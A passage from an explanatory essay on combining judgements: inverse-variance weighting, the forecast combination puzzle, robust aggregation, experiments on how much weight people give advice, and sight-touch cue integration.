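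If the driver is unsure about the variances, she can include her doubt in the calculation. Suppose she consults two friends, one with an SD of 10 and the other with an SD of 20, and she is 75% sure which is which. The expected variance is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 400 = 175 for the friend she thinks is better and 325 for the other. Weighting by the inverse of these gives the favoured friend a weight of 0.65 and the combined estimate an expected variance of 114, compared with 125 for averaging and 175 for picking the favoured friend. If she instead used weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which would be right if she were certain, the expected variance would be 125, the same as for averaging.

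Doubt about who is better therefore moves the best weights towards equality. If she had no idea which friend was better, both expected variances would be 250, and equal averaging would be inverse-variance weighting. (This assumes that she fixes the weights before hearing the estimates.)

### The PAR model, and why people pick

Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared averaging with picking in a 2009 paper, *Strategies for Revising Judgment*. Their PAR model, as Bednarik and Schultze describe it, has three parameters. A is the difference in ability between the judge and the adviser, P is the judge's chance of detecting who is better, and R is how much of the information in the two estimates is redundant. Picking does well when the difference is large and easy to see, and it gains further when both people share a bias. Averaging does better in most other conditions.

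When accuracy is measured by squared error, picking one person's opinion beats averaging two only if the judge identifies the better person more than three times in four, however large the gap between them. For smaller gaps, the judge has to be right more often. If the two people's variances are 1 and 4, a judge who picks the better person with probability P has an expected variance of P + 4(1 − P). Averaging gives 1.25, so picking is better only if P is above 11/12, or about 92%. If the variances are 1 and 9, P must be above about 81%.

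Redundancy weakens the case for averaging, because less of the error cancels. If two people's errors are independent, an equal average is more accurate than the more reliable person's opinion as long as the ratio of their error variances is below three. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, that limit falls to 1.7.

Soll and Larrick measured accuracy by average absolute error, which makes it easy to see why averaging helps. If the town is 120 kilometres away, the driver's 100 is off by 20 and her friends' 130 is off by 10. Their midpoint of 115 is off by 5, because the two estimates lie on either side of the truth. Psychologists call this bracketing. If the town is 140 kilometres away, both estimates are too low, and the midpoint is off by 25, the average of 40 and 10. Averaging two estimates is never worse, on average, than picking one at random, and it is better whenever they bracket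 the truth.

People nevertheless tend to pick. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) reports that in one representative study from the 2009 paper, participants kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10.0% of the time, and moved between 40% and 60% of the way only 17.5% of the time. They used other weights in the remaining third or so of cases. Bednarik and Schultze think this third strategy, weighting, deserves more attention than the PAR model gives it, since weighting with a rough idea of the ratio does better than switching between averaging and picking in a wide range of situations. Their case is strongest for people without a large bias in their own favour. In the 2009 data, people who often averaged also usually did better than people who often picked.

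One reason people pick a single opinion is that they underestimate how much averaging can reduce error. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five committee members who forecast attendance at films, with average errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how large the error would be if the committee averaged its forecasts, 67 of the adults answered 30, the average of the five errors. That would be right only if the members always erred in the same direction. If their errors were independent and normally distributed, the answer would be about 15. Still, the best member's average error was 10, so someone who knew which member that was should have preferred that member's forecasts to the equal average of all five.

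Outside such examples, the best member of a group is hard to identify. Mannes and colleagues describe a newspaper panel of roughly 50 economists. Sung Won Sohn was its most accurate forecaster in the second half of 2005, but his growth and inflation forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th and 32nd. Mannes and colleagues propose averaging the three to six people with the best records, so that a judge has to identify good forecasters but doesn't need to know which one is best. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 economic forecasts made between 1969 and 2009. The small groups' averages almost always beat the member with the best record, and regularly beat the averages of much larger groups.

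People also treat their own opinion differently from other people's. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes gave participants identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgements. Participants often ignored advice when they revised an estimate of their own, but they averaged when they combined two estimates from others. Since the feedback was the same, a lack of information about accuracy can't explain the difference.

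### Unequal weights in a larger group

The cost formula extends to any number of independent, unbiased people. If person i's weight is wrong by dᵢ and all the weights still add up to one:

variance = smallest possible variance + Σ(dᵢ² × σᵢ²)

Klein and Sprenger, in *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013), prove two results about when unequal weights beat equal ones. The second, which follows directly from this formula, requires each person's weight to lie between the equal share and that person's best weight. Each weight is then at least as close to the best one as the equal share is, so every term in the sum is no larger than under equal weights.

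This can hold even if the weights rank people wrongly. Suppose three people have variances of 200, 250 and 1,000, so the best weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Someone who mistakes the second person for the most reliable might use 0.36, 0.40 and 0.24. Because these weights still give the least reliable person less than an equal share, the SD is 11.1, compared with 12.7 for equal weights and 10 for the best ones.

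The other result is that unequal weights beat equal weights if a more accurate person never gets less weight than a less accurate one, and if the ratio between any two people's weights is no more extreme than inverse-variance weighting would make it. Both results favour weights that differ from equal weights in the right direction, but not by too much.

Klein and Sprenger then relax the assumptions. A bias that everyone shares doesn't affect the comparison, because any weights that add up to one leave it unchanged. The results also hold when errors are correlated, if the more accurate people's errors are less correlated with those of the rest of the group. But if the people with the most weight are also the most biased, equal weights can be more accurate.

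They also consider a group whose members know their own accuracy, and each asks for the weight they would deserve if the others were typical members. If everyone has a low opinion of the typical member, everyone asks for nearly all the weight. Once the group rescales these requests to add up to one, the weights are almost equal. Underrating the others therefore wastes what people know about their own accuracy, although in this model the group still does no worse than equal averaging.

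The theorems define good weights but don't provide a way to find them. A group that doesn't independently know its members' abilities has to estimate the weights from past performance, and this has often worked poorly.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Equal weighting can work well even when, as in economics, there are many forecasts of the same quantity and long records of past errors from which to estimate weights. Stock and Watson (2004) tested combinations of forecasts in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from individual predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a benchmark that predicted growth from its own past. Combined forecasts often beat the benchmark. The most successful combinations, such as the simple mean, were those that responded least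 to each forecast's recent performance.

Simple combinations of forecasts have repeatedly outperformed sophisticated ones, a result that Stock and Watson called the forecast combination puzzle. It is a puzzle because an optimiser could have chosen equal weights.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. They support this with simulations and a re-examination of some of Stock and Watson's earlier results. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) summarises their argument as saying that an estimated weight can vary so much from sample to sample that it is often further from the best weight than an equal weight is. Smith and Wallis also support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecasts when estimating weights.

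The table above shows how demanding the task is. If one forecaster's variance is 1.2 times another's, collecting 120 past errors from each takes thirty years of quarterly forecasts, during which neither forecaster's ability may change. The task is even harder with larger groups. Suppose everyone is equally good, and we weight people in inverse proportion to their average squared error over ten past forecasts. With two people, this raises the variance of the combined forecast by 9% over equal weighting. In a very large group the increase is a third, because some people will have been lucky in those ten forecasts and will get far too much weight. Bednarik and Schultze accept this argument for large groups, but point out that a judge with one adviser has only one ratio to estimate.

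Estimation error explains the puzzle only if the best weights would gain little over equal weights. Graham Elliott worked out limits on these gains in 2011, and according to *Forecast combinations* the gains are often too small to make up for the estimation error. *From Many Models, One* (2025) reports a later result by Elliott and Liao that under realistic restrictions on how forecast errors vary together, the gains can be small even if the best weights are known exactly. Small gains are also hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must differ surprisingly widely before a standard test can tell the resulting forecasts apart, because variability in the underlying forecasts swamps the effect of the weights.

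Stock and Watson found their result hard to explain unless the economy's behavior changes over time, and such changes probably do matter. A forecaster who did well in the 1970s may have done so for reasons that no longer apply. But estimation error alone would produce the puzzle, at least for forecasters of similar ability.

The puzzle may also weaken when forecasters correct for other faults. A combined forecast's errors tend to persist from one period to the next, so *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) adjusts the forecast for its past errors. This made estimated optimal weights competitive on data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, where they had previously performed badly. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated series with known correct weights, so the network doesn't have to learn the weights from one short record.

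### Two tests from 2026

The puzzle concerns forecasters who are about equally good, but in the software projects Ihsine and Ihsine studied, the human was far more accurate than the three models. The human's estimates were off by an average factor of about 1.27. Weighting all four estimates equally raised the error to a factor of 1.58. Weights based on each source's past squared errors gave the human 61% and lowered the error to a factor of 1.37. Those weights imply that each model's squared error was between four and five times the human's, well above the limit of three, so picking the human was right. A method that also accounted for correlations between the errors, without allowing negative weights, gave the human 90% and came close to the human's own accuracy.

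The study had no human estimates for its other three datasets, which cover 77, 499 and 63 projects, and the three models were closer in accuracy on them. Compared with the model that had the best record, equal weights reduced the average error by 5.8%, 1.5% and 8.6%, and weights based on past squared errors reduced it by 6.2%, 1.6% and 7.9%. Weighting by past errors was therefore barely different from weighting equally. None of the reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero, because the 100 random splits of each dataset reused the same projects.

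In one dataset, Ihsine and Ihsine could also predict later projects from earlier ones, as a forecaster must. Equal weights then did 1.6% worse than the best single model, while the method that allowed for correlations did 5.7% better. The evidence is weak because there were only 19 later projects, but it suggests that equal weights are risky when one model may be much worse than the others.

Estimated weights did much better in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which combines probability forecasts by large language models. The study sorts 70 models into 16 overlapping groups that answered the same questions, then tests whether pairs of weaker models can match the most accurate model in each group. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

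| Method of combining two weaker models | Pairs that matched or beat the best model | Pairs at least as accurate as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of probabilities | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Learned weights on probabilities | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Equal average of log odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Learned weights on log odds | 7.5% | 91.2% |

Each group had more than 1,000 shared questions. The researchers used about half of them to learn the weights, so they had roughly 500 or more outcomes from which to estimate two numbers, far more than an economist usually has. On this evidence, estimated weights can beat equal ones by a wide margin when the record of past outcomes is long enough.

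But part of the gain may not come from differences in reliability. The learned weights don't have to add up to one, so they can also correct a tendency to say "yes" too often, which an equal average can't do. For example, weights of 0.4 and 0.4 turn two forecasts of 0.6 into 0.48. Peng and colleagues report that recalibrating models individually doesn't generally explain their results, but the comparison in the table still combines weighting with rescaling. They also split the questions at random, so closely related questions could end up in both halves, which would favour the learned weights.

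The researchers identified the best model and the weaker ones from their scores on the test questions, so the 28.1% doesn't mean that someone could have chosen a winning pair in advance either. With learned weights on probabilities, at least one pair matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 8 groups under equal averaging. Adding a third, fourth or fifth model made little difference.

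### Guarding against the worst case

Someone with no record of the experts' reliability can look for a rule that does tolerably well whatever the truth is. Tang and Zhang (2026) call this approach robust forecast aggregation in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, and describe it as optimising a combined forecast for the worst case when the information structure is unknown. The information structure consists of how likely the event is, what evidence each expert might see, and how that evidence relates to the event and to the other experts' evidence.

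For two estimates of a distance, the idea favors averaging equally. If one friend's estimate has an SD of 10 and the other's has an SD of 20, and the driver doesn't know which is which, equal weights give a variance of 125 either way. Any other weights would give a higher variance if she put more weight on the less reliable friend's estimate.

Combining probabilities is harder because the right answer also depends on the prior. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) gives the example of a patient whose two doctors use different tests and put her chance of having a disease at 70% and 60%. If 15% of people have the disease and the doctors have allowed for this correctly, the log-odds rule gives 95%, since each test must have been strong evidence to raise the probability so far. The patient can't make that calculation if she doesn't know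 the 15% base rate. One robust rule replaces the missing prior with the average of the two forecasts, 65%, which gives a combined probability of 65%.

Researchers compare such rules by their regret, a measure that Arieli and co-authors introduced in 2018. Regret is a rule's expected extra squared error compared with an ideal forecaster who knows the information structure and sees all the evidence. It is measured in the structure where the rule does worst. For two perfect Bayesians with conditionally independent evidence, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225. Since regret is also the expected squared distance from the ideal forecast, every rule has some structure in which it typically misses that forecast by about 0.15. If the evidence can have any form of dependence, no rule has a useful guarantee.

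Two experts who partly ignore the prior can be easier to combine than two perfect Bayesians. Suppose each counts only half of the prior's log odds. Adding their log odds then counts the prior once, so the person combining them gets the ideal answer without knowing the prior. Kong and colleagues use this to design rules for experts who neglect the prior to different degrees.

Tang and Zhang show that partial knowledge of the information structure can also help. Suppose there are equal numbers of three types of patient. One doctor can't tell types A and B apart and gives both a 0.3 chance of disease, but gives type C 0.7. Another gives type A 0.1 but can't tell B and C apart and gives both 0.6. If both doctors are well calibrated, A's rate is 0.1 and the average for A and B is 0.3, so B's rate must be 0.5. Averaging the two forecasts for a type B patient, 0.3 and 0.6, would give 0.45. Finding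 the exact answer requires knowing which patients each doctor groups together, but not how likely each type is to have the disease.

When Kong and colleagues tested their robust rules on forecasts by real people, the simple average had a lower squared error over the whole sample. Some participants ignored the prior and some used it correctly, but others gave it too much weight or simply reported it as their forecast. Some of the robust rules did beat the average among participants who neglected the prior, which is how the theory assumes forecasters behave. To choose between the average and a robust rule, a person would have to know how the forecasters reason, but robust rules are supposed to work without that kind of knowledge.

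## How much weight do people give to one other person's judgement?

If the driver consults one friend who is exactly as good at estimating distances as she is, she should move her estimate halfway to the friend's. Most people in her position move less than that. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because people often know less about someone else's accuracy than about their own, and many experiments leave the adviser's accuracy vague. Two research teams addressed this problem in studies published in 2026. One told people how accurate both sources were, and the other gave people and their partners the same kind of evidence. In both studies, people still favoured their own information.

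### The average across 129 datasets

Bailey and colleagues combined the results of 53 articles that used the judge-adviser design. The articles contain 129 independent datasets, with 17,296 people and 346 measurements of the weight of advice. The mean weight was 39%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 42%.

The weight varied widely between experiments. The variances that Bailey and colleagues report imply that mean weights have an SD of about 16 percentage points across experimental conditions, so a new experiment could easily find 25% or 55%. Only the way researchers described the adviser had an effect of its own once Bailey and colleagues took the other characteristics into account. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested it was poor (from a novice, for example), 37% when the description was neutral (another participant) and 48% when it suggested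 the advice was good (an expert). Age, gender and the individualism of a country's culture made no detectable difference, though only one study included people over 65.

When the description was neutral, people moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as ratings of a service or forecasts of a share price. The 35% figure is the better guide to how the driver would treat an ordinary friend's estimate of a distance.

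The true averages may be somewhat lower. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies that found low weights are missing from the published literature, and a standard correction for this lowers the average for good advisers from 48% to 41%. Experimenters also usually record a move away from the advice as zero instead of a negative number, which raises the average slightly.

### When half is the right weight

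Bailey and colleagues compare the 39% with a benchmark of 50%, but inverse-variance weighting recommends 50% only if the judge and the adviser are equally accurate. The rule also works backwards. If the driver's SD is 20 kilometres, each of the average weights would be right for a friend with a particular SD:

| Description of the adviser | Mean weight of advice | Adviser's SD that would justify it (km) |
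|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 32% | 29 |
| Neutral | 37% | 26 |
| High quality | 48% | 21 |

So people treat an adviser who sounds like an expert as slightly less accurate than themselves. That is hard to defend on questions where they have no expertise of their own. If the expert's SD is half the judge's, the right weight on the expert's estimate is 80%.

The 37% for neutral advisers is less clearly a mistake, even if the advisers come from the same pool as the judges. Suppose nine people in ten make careful estimates with an SD of 20 kilometres, and the tenth guesses carelessly with an SD of 50. Each judge knows whether their own estimate was careful but not whether their adviser's was, so the adviser's expected variance is 0.9 × 400 + 0.1 × 2,500 = 610. A careful judge should then give the advice a weight of 400 ÷ (400 + 610), or 0.40. A careless judge should give it 0.80, but only one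 judge in ten is careless, so the average should be 0.44. An average below one-half doesn't prove that people are biased. To show bias, an experimenter has to control what people know about both sources.

How much accuracy a low weight loses also depends on how accurate the adviser is. If the driver and her friend both have an SD of 20, a weight of 0.39 gives her an SD of 14.5, only slightly worse than the 14.1 she would get from equal weights. But if 0.39 is her average over many questions, and she adopts the friend's figure on 39% of them and ignores it on the rest, her SD stays at 20. If the friend's SD is only 10, a weight of 0.48 gives the driver an SD of 11.5, and she would do better to adopt the friend's figure outright.

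### Seven artificial advisers

Zonca and colleagues designed their moving-dots task so that they could calculate the right weight for every decision. Participants watched dots for half a second, some moving in the same direction and the rest appearing and disappearing at random. They marked the direction they thought they had seen and gave the probability, from 0% to 100%, that they were within 10 degrees of the truth. After seeing the advice and giving a final answer, they saw the true direction. The researchers paid participants for accurate answers both before and after the advice.

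Each participant worked with seven advisers, one at a time, for 54 trials each. The researchers built the advisers from the participant's own record. One was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and one was 20 points less accurate. Two were as accurate as the participant, but one was 20 points more confident on average and the other 20 points less. Two others differed in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy. The correlation was about 0.7 for one, so its confidence was a good guide to when it was right, and zero for the other. The seventh matched the participant in all these respects.

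The benchmark is a Bayesian model that has the same information as the participant. On each trial, it combines both judgements and both confidence ratings with what earlier feedback has revealed about each party, namely how accurate they are, how confident they usually are, and how well their confidence predicts their accuracy. It then calculates how probable each direction is and takes the centre of that distribution as the best final answer. After each trial, it receives the true direction and updates its estimates of both parties. When a new adviser arrives, its estimates for that adviser start from scratch. The position of the best answer between the two judgements gives the best weight on the adviser's judgement for that trial, which can be well above one-half if the adviser is sure and the participant is not.

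In the first experiment, 46 people gave their adviser's judgement a mean weight of 0.36. The advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the weight should have averaged about 0.5. Advice still raised the share of accurate answers from 42% to 51%. The benchmark would have added another 4.6 percentage points, averaged over the seven advisers, so people obtained about two-thirds of the possible gain.

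They lost the most with the best advisers:

| Adviser, compared with the participant | Shortfall from the benchmark, first experiment (points) | Second experiment (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence tracks accuracy closely | 8 | 6 |
| The same in every respect | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points less confident | 4 | not significant |
| 20 points more confident | 3 (not significant) | not significant |
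| 20 points less accurate | 1 (not significant) | not significant |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 | not significant |

With the most accurate adviser, people improved by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy its answers. The benchmark finished 6 points above the adviser, because even the less accurate party's judgement contains some information.

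People responded to the adviser's accuracy, but only about a third as strongly as they should have. According to the study's regression estimates, a 20-point advantage in accuracy raised an adviser's weight by about 0.06, when it should have raised it by about 0.17. An adviser who was 20 points more confident on average, but no more accurate, also gained about 0.06. People also used the adviser's confidence on a particular trial much less than they should have by the benchmark, though they used their own confidence almost as much as they should have.

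One possible reason is that people hadn't worked out how good the advisers were. When the researchers asked them after each block, they rated the best adviser only 10 points above themselves, when the actual gap was 20. In the second experiment, with 43 new participants, the researchers therefore showed people their own and the adviser's average accuracy and confidence before each block, with a graph of how well each party's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

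This made little difference. The mean weight was 0.35, and accuracy rose from 43% to 53%. The shortfall with the most accurate adviser fell only from 12 points to 10, and people's final accuracy was again below that adviser's, this time by 4 points. They made slightly better use of differences in confidence, but overall their weights were no closer to the benchmark than in the first experiment. Not knowing how accurate the adviser was therefore can't be the main reason for the low weights, at least in this task.

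Individual results varied widely around the averages. The third of participants whose weights were closest to the benchmark improved by 13 points on average, and by 7 points even with the least accurate adviser. The third whose weights were furthest from it gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 with the least accurate one.

### Evidence from the same urn

Even someone who has seen an adviser's record might doubt that it will continue. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, avoid this problem by giving two people the same kind of evidence. An urn holds 20 balls, of which between 4 and 16 are red, with each number equally likely. A participant draws 1, 5 or 9 balls, replacing each one before the next draw, and then guesses how many in the urn are red. A red ball is equally good evidence whoever draws it, so participants don't need to allow for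 differences in skill.

The first experiment took place in Chennai, India, with 500 people. In one round, participants drew two sets of balls themselves. In another, they drew one set, a partner drew the second, and the two talked face to face for as long as they liked before each guessed privately. The researchers later chose one guess by either partner at random, paid for its accuracy and split the money equally between the two, so neither had a financial reason to hide information or ignore it. An exact guess earned each partner 105 rupees, nearly a third of typical daily earnings in the sample.

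Conlon and colleagues measured how much people's final guess rose for each extra red ball, net of white ones, in the second set of draws. It rose by 0.52 balls if people had drawn the set themselves and by 0.24 if their partner had, which is 54% less. To test whether poor communication explained this, the experimenter told participants in another round exactly what their partner had drawn. The response fell to 0.07, which is 86% less than for their own draws. It rose to 0.28 when they had also talked to their partner. People also earned less by neglecting their partner's draws, since each extra draw raised their expected earnings by 3.31 rupees if it was their own but by only 0.57 rupees if it was their partner's and the two had talked.

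The second experiment, with 292 people, tested whether participants simply didn't trust what they heard. Partners sat side by side and watched each other draw balls, but they still responded 41% less to their partner's balls than to their own. The pandemic ended this experiment well short of the 800 people planned, and some of its other variations gave uncertain results. For example, when the experimenter described the partner's balls one at a time, the gap was 38% but not statistically significant.

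The third experiment moved online, with 4,489 people in the United States and Britain. Here the gap was much smaller. People who clicked to draw their own balls and then read a summary of their partner's responded 17% less to the partner's. Showing both sets with the same animation left the gap at 19%. But when people no longer had to click for their own balls, and only a label distinguished "your" marbles from the partner's, the gap fell to 4% and was no longer significant. (A second analysis, which took account of the number of draws and the payment rule, still found a significant gap in this condition.)

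These percentages look larger than shortfalls in the weight of advice because they compare the partner's evidence with one's own instead of with the total. If both people have drawn the same number of balls, a response that is 54% weaker means weights in the ratio 0.46 to 1, so the partner's evidence gets 32% of the total weight:

| Experiment | Weaker response to partner's draws | Equivalent weight of advice |
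|---|---|---|
| Chennai, after a discussion | 54% | 0.32 |
| Chennai, told by the experimenter | 86% | 0.12 |
| Chennai, told and then discussed | 46% | 0.35 |
| Chennai, watched the partner draw | 41% | 0.37 |
| Online, read a summary | 17% | 0.45 |
| Online, saw the same animation | 19% | 0.45 |
| Online, labels only | 4% | 0.49 |

Most of the Chennai results are close to what Bailey and colleagues found for ordinary advice, but the online results are close to equal weighting. Conlon and colleagues don't know why the results differ. Online participants had about twice as many years of education, but within each experiment less educated people didn't discount their partner's information more. The online partner was also a stranger whom participants never saw, and clicking a button is a weaker experience than reaching into an urn. The direction of the effect is therefore better established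 than its size.

### Husbands and wives

Strangers may have little practice at using each other's information. *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same urn task with 400 married couples in Chennai, who also shared the reward equally. Wives responded about 10% less to their husband's draws than to their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Husbands responded 46% less to their wife's draws than to their own. When the experimenter told husbands directly what their wife had drawn, the gap was larger, at 83%.

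Husbands had no good reason for this. The two sexes did equally well when they played alone, and wives outperformed their husbands in 48% of couples. Husbands also correctly believed that their wives were as good at the task as they were. Wives thought their husbands were better, but this can't justify weighting the draws themselves differently, since skill doesn't affect which ball comes out of an urn.

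Conlon and colleagues compared the couples with the 500 strangers from their first urn experiment. Among strangers, men and women both discounted their partner's draws by about half. Husbands therefore treated their wives' draws much like a stranger's, while wives gave their husbands' draws more weight than they gave those of strangers of either sex. A general difference between men and women is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. The researchers suggest that norms of deference within marriage may matter. In couples where the husband made more of the household decisions, both spouses gave his draws relatively more weight after a discussion, although this is only a correlation.

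The couples also had to agree on a joint guess before making their private ones. On average, the joint guesses weighted the husband's and wife's draws equally. Only about half of the participants then repeated the joint guess in private, so many had agreed to a compromise they didn't fully accept. An extra draw by the wife raised the expected earnings from the joint guess, but it raised those from the husband's private guess by 64% less.

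### Why people favour their own information

A long-standing explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's, so their own seems better supported. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) write that individuals are "privy to their own thoughts".

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested this by secretly swapping people's answers. In their first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers beside another participant's and could revise it. For one country, the researchers labelled the person's own answer as the other participant's, and labelled a number they had supplied as the person's own. About a quarter said afterwards that they had noticed a change. The others favoured the number they wrongly believed to be theirs. If they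 had been relying on their original reasons, they should have preferred the "advice", because those reasons had produced it.

People might still invent reasons for whichever answer they think is their own. Trouche and colleagues consider this unlikely too, because time pressure didn't reduce the bias in a later experiment. The urn experiments are even harder to reconcile with either version, since the colours of the balls were the only reasons available, and participants knew both sets of colours.

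Another possible explanation is anchoring, since people may start from their first estimate and adjust too little. But that would produce many small adjustments, whereas Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, note that people often don't adjust at all and sometimes adopt the advice completely. Anchoring would also make people favour whatever they learn first. In Chennai, people who drew both sets of balls themselves gave slightly more weight to the second set. When participants learned their partner's draws before making their own, they still responded 53% less to their partner's draws than to their own.

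Even so, forming an opinion first does seem to matter. Trouche and colleagues report that Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found people use others' opinions in a largely unbiased way when they haven't been able to form their own beforehand. This could be because they have no estimate to anchor on, or equally because they have no opinion of their own to favour.

Overconfidence is only part of the reason people give their own judgement too much weight. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, Soll and Mannes compared two leading explanations, people's access to their own reasons and their inflated beliefs about their own ability, and found neither adequate. Trouche and colleagues report that Soll and Mannes's participants overrated themselves relative to their advisers, but still gave themselves too much weight after the analysis accounted for this. Removing the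 cues on which participants had based their estimates didn't reduce the bias either.

In the dot experiments, participants were far too sure of their answers but didn't think they were better than their advisers. Their mean confidence was 69%, while only 46% of their answers were accurate. They estimated their own accuracy at 55% and their advisers' at 56%. Overrating oneself and others equally gives no reason to depart from equal weights. In the second experiment, mean confidence was lower, at 63%, after participants received information about accuracy, but they did not give advice more weight. Within each experiment, more overconfident people used advice less well, so overconfidence may still explain some of the differences between individuals.

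Wang and Du propose that people discount advice because they are confident in themselves and have little trust in the adviser. They asked students to estimate the number of coins in photographs of a glass. In their first study, the mean weight of advice was 0.24, and ratings of confidence and trust together explained about half of the variation between people. The weight was 0.45 for blurred photographs, which lowered confidence, and 0.36 for clear ones. Students who were told that their adviser had training gave the advice a weight of 0.51, while those who were told that the adviser was an untrained novice gave it 0.20.

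This is good evidence that trust affects how much weight people give advice, but weaker evidence that low trust causes them to give it too little. The trained adviser's estimates were more accurate, so a higher weight was correct. Students also rated their trust after deciding how far to move, and someone who has just ignored advice may justify the decision by rating the advice poorly. Low trust can't easily explain why people discounted balls they watched their partner draw. It may have contributed when the experimenter reported the draws, since talking to the partner afterwards raised the response from 0.07 to 0.28.

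The remaining possibility is that people have the right information but combine it badly. Zonca and colleagues distinguish two errors. People start from a weight that favours themselves, and they then adjust it too little when the adviser is better or worse. The second error explains why the losses were largest with the best advisers. This account fits the evidence better than the others, but it doesn't explain why people start by favouring themselves. The benchmark also leaves out the mental effort of working out a new weight on every trial.

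Conlon and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to information they gather by their own actions. When people no longer had to click to produce their own marbles, the gap fell from 19% to 4%, which is the most direct evidence for any of these explanations. Memory explains at most part of the gap, since people who could recall both sets of marbles perfectly still responded 9% less to their partner's, though this difference was only marginally significant. Rivalry doesn't explain the gap, which was no smaller when the partner made no guesses. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because doubling the reward didn't reduce it.

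The results for swapped answers and for labels both fit the idea that people favour what they think is the product of their own effort. People whose answers were swapped favoured a number they had never produced, but they believed they had produced it, whereas the online participants knew they had done nothing to obtain "their" marbles. People seem to show this preference without noticing. In the online experiment, 77% of people said they had treated both sets of marbles the same, and those people still responded 15% less to their partner's.

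### Whether caution is sensible

Trouche and colleagues argue that discounting other people's opinions is useful. Other people's interests rarely match one's own exactly, so what they say may be misleading in a way that one's own eyesight is not. A person who gives unsupported claims less weight by default, but gives more weight to speakers who offer good arguments or prove competent and honest, will be harder to exploit. They call this "vigilant conservatism". It explains why the habit might have evolved and is compatible with several accounts of how it works in the mind.

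The argument is plausible for everyday advice. A car salesman's opinion of a car deserves less weight than an equally knowledgeable friend's, and a person who has just met an adviser may not know whether the adviser is more like the salesman or the friend. Even with no suspicion of dishonesty, a 10% chance that the adviser was careless was enough to justify a weight of 0.40 in the earlier example. A cautious but persuadable person would also give more weight to experts and to partners they had talked to, as people do.

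The theory explains the urn experiments less well. Partners shared the reward equally, so neither could gain by misleading the other. More importantly, the theory concerns what others communicate, yet participants discounted even the balls they saw their partner draw. Husbands also discounted their wives' draws about as much as a stranger's, although they had far more opportunity to learn whether their wives were honest. A default that ignores the difference between seeing and being told is not well suited to guarding against deception, although an evolved default may sometimes operate where it isn't needed.

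People who are sensibly cautious about someone else's judgement should also give it more weight when they learn that it is reliable. If the driver doesn't know how accurate her friend is, moving 40% of the way towards the friend's estimate may be right. If she then learns that the friend's estimates have half the SD of her own, she should move 80% of the way. Participants in the second dot experiment had this kind of information about a much more accurate adviser, and feedback after every trial, but still gave the advice less than half the weight.

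## Can people tell how reliable others are, and do they use it?

People who give good advisers too little weight can still use inverse-variance weighting. When they look at an object they are holding, they use it to combine the size estimates from their eyes and fingers.

### Sight and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the height of a simulated ridge, about 55 millimetres tall, which they could see on a display and grasp between finger and thumb. To predict the right weights for sight and touch, the researchers first measured how precise each sense was alone. People saw or felt two ridges in turn and said which was taller. The threshold was how much taller a ridge had to be for people to pick it 84% of the time. This is √2 times the SD of a single estimate, because each comparison contains the errors of two estimates.

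The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For sight, it was 4% when the picture was clear and 20% when the researchers added the most visual noise. Squared thresholds are proportional to variances, so the inverse-variance weights are:

weight on sight = touch threshold² ÷ (sight threshold² + touch threshold²)

This gives sight a weight of 0.82 when the picture is clear and 0.15 when it is noisiest.

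Ernst and Banks measured the weights people actually used by making ridges whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres. Suppose a ridge looks 58 millimetres tall but feels 52. If it seems as tall as an ordinary ridge of 57 millimetres, the weight on sight is 5/6. The measured weight on sight fell as the noise rose, and stayed close to the predicted weight. Using both senses also made people's judgements more precise, by about as much as the formula for the combined variance predicts.

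People did this without feedback. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so they must have set the weights within the one second that each ridge was present. Ernst and Banks suggest that the brain may not need to calculate variances. If different neurons respond most to different heights, then the noisier the picture, the broader the peak of activity it produces. Multiplying the activity from sight by the activity from touch gives a combined peak nearer the sharper one, just as multiplying two bell curves gave the driver 124.

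The original experiment tested only four observers, but Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) cite a second study of sight and touch that also found nearly optimal combination. In the original experiment, the seen and felt heights never differed by more than 11%, and nobody noticed a conflict. Ernst and Banks think people might discount one sense if the gap were larger, as the driver discounted her friends' estimate when they said 300 kilometres.

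### What two people can tell each other

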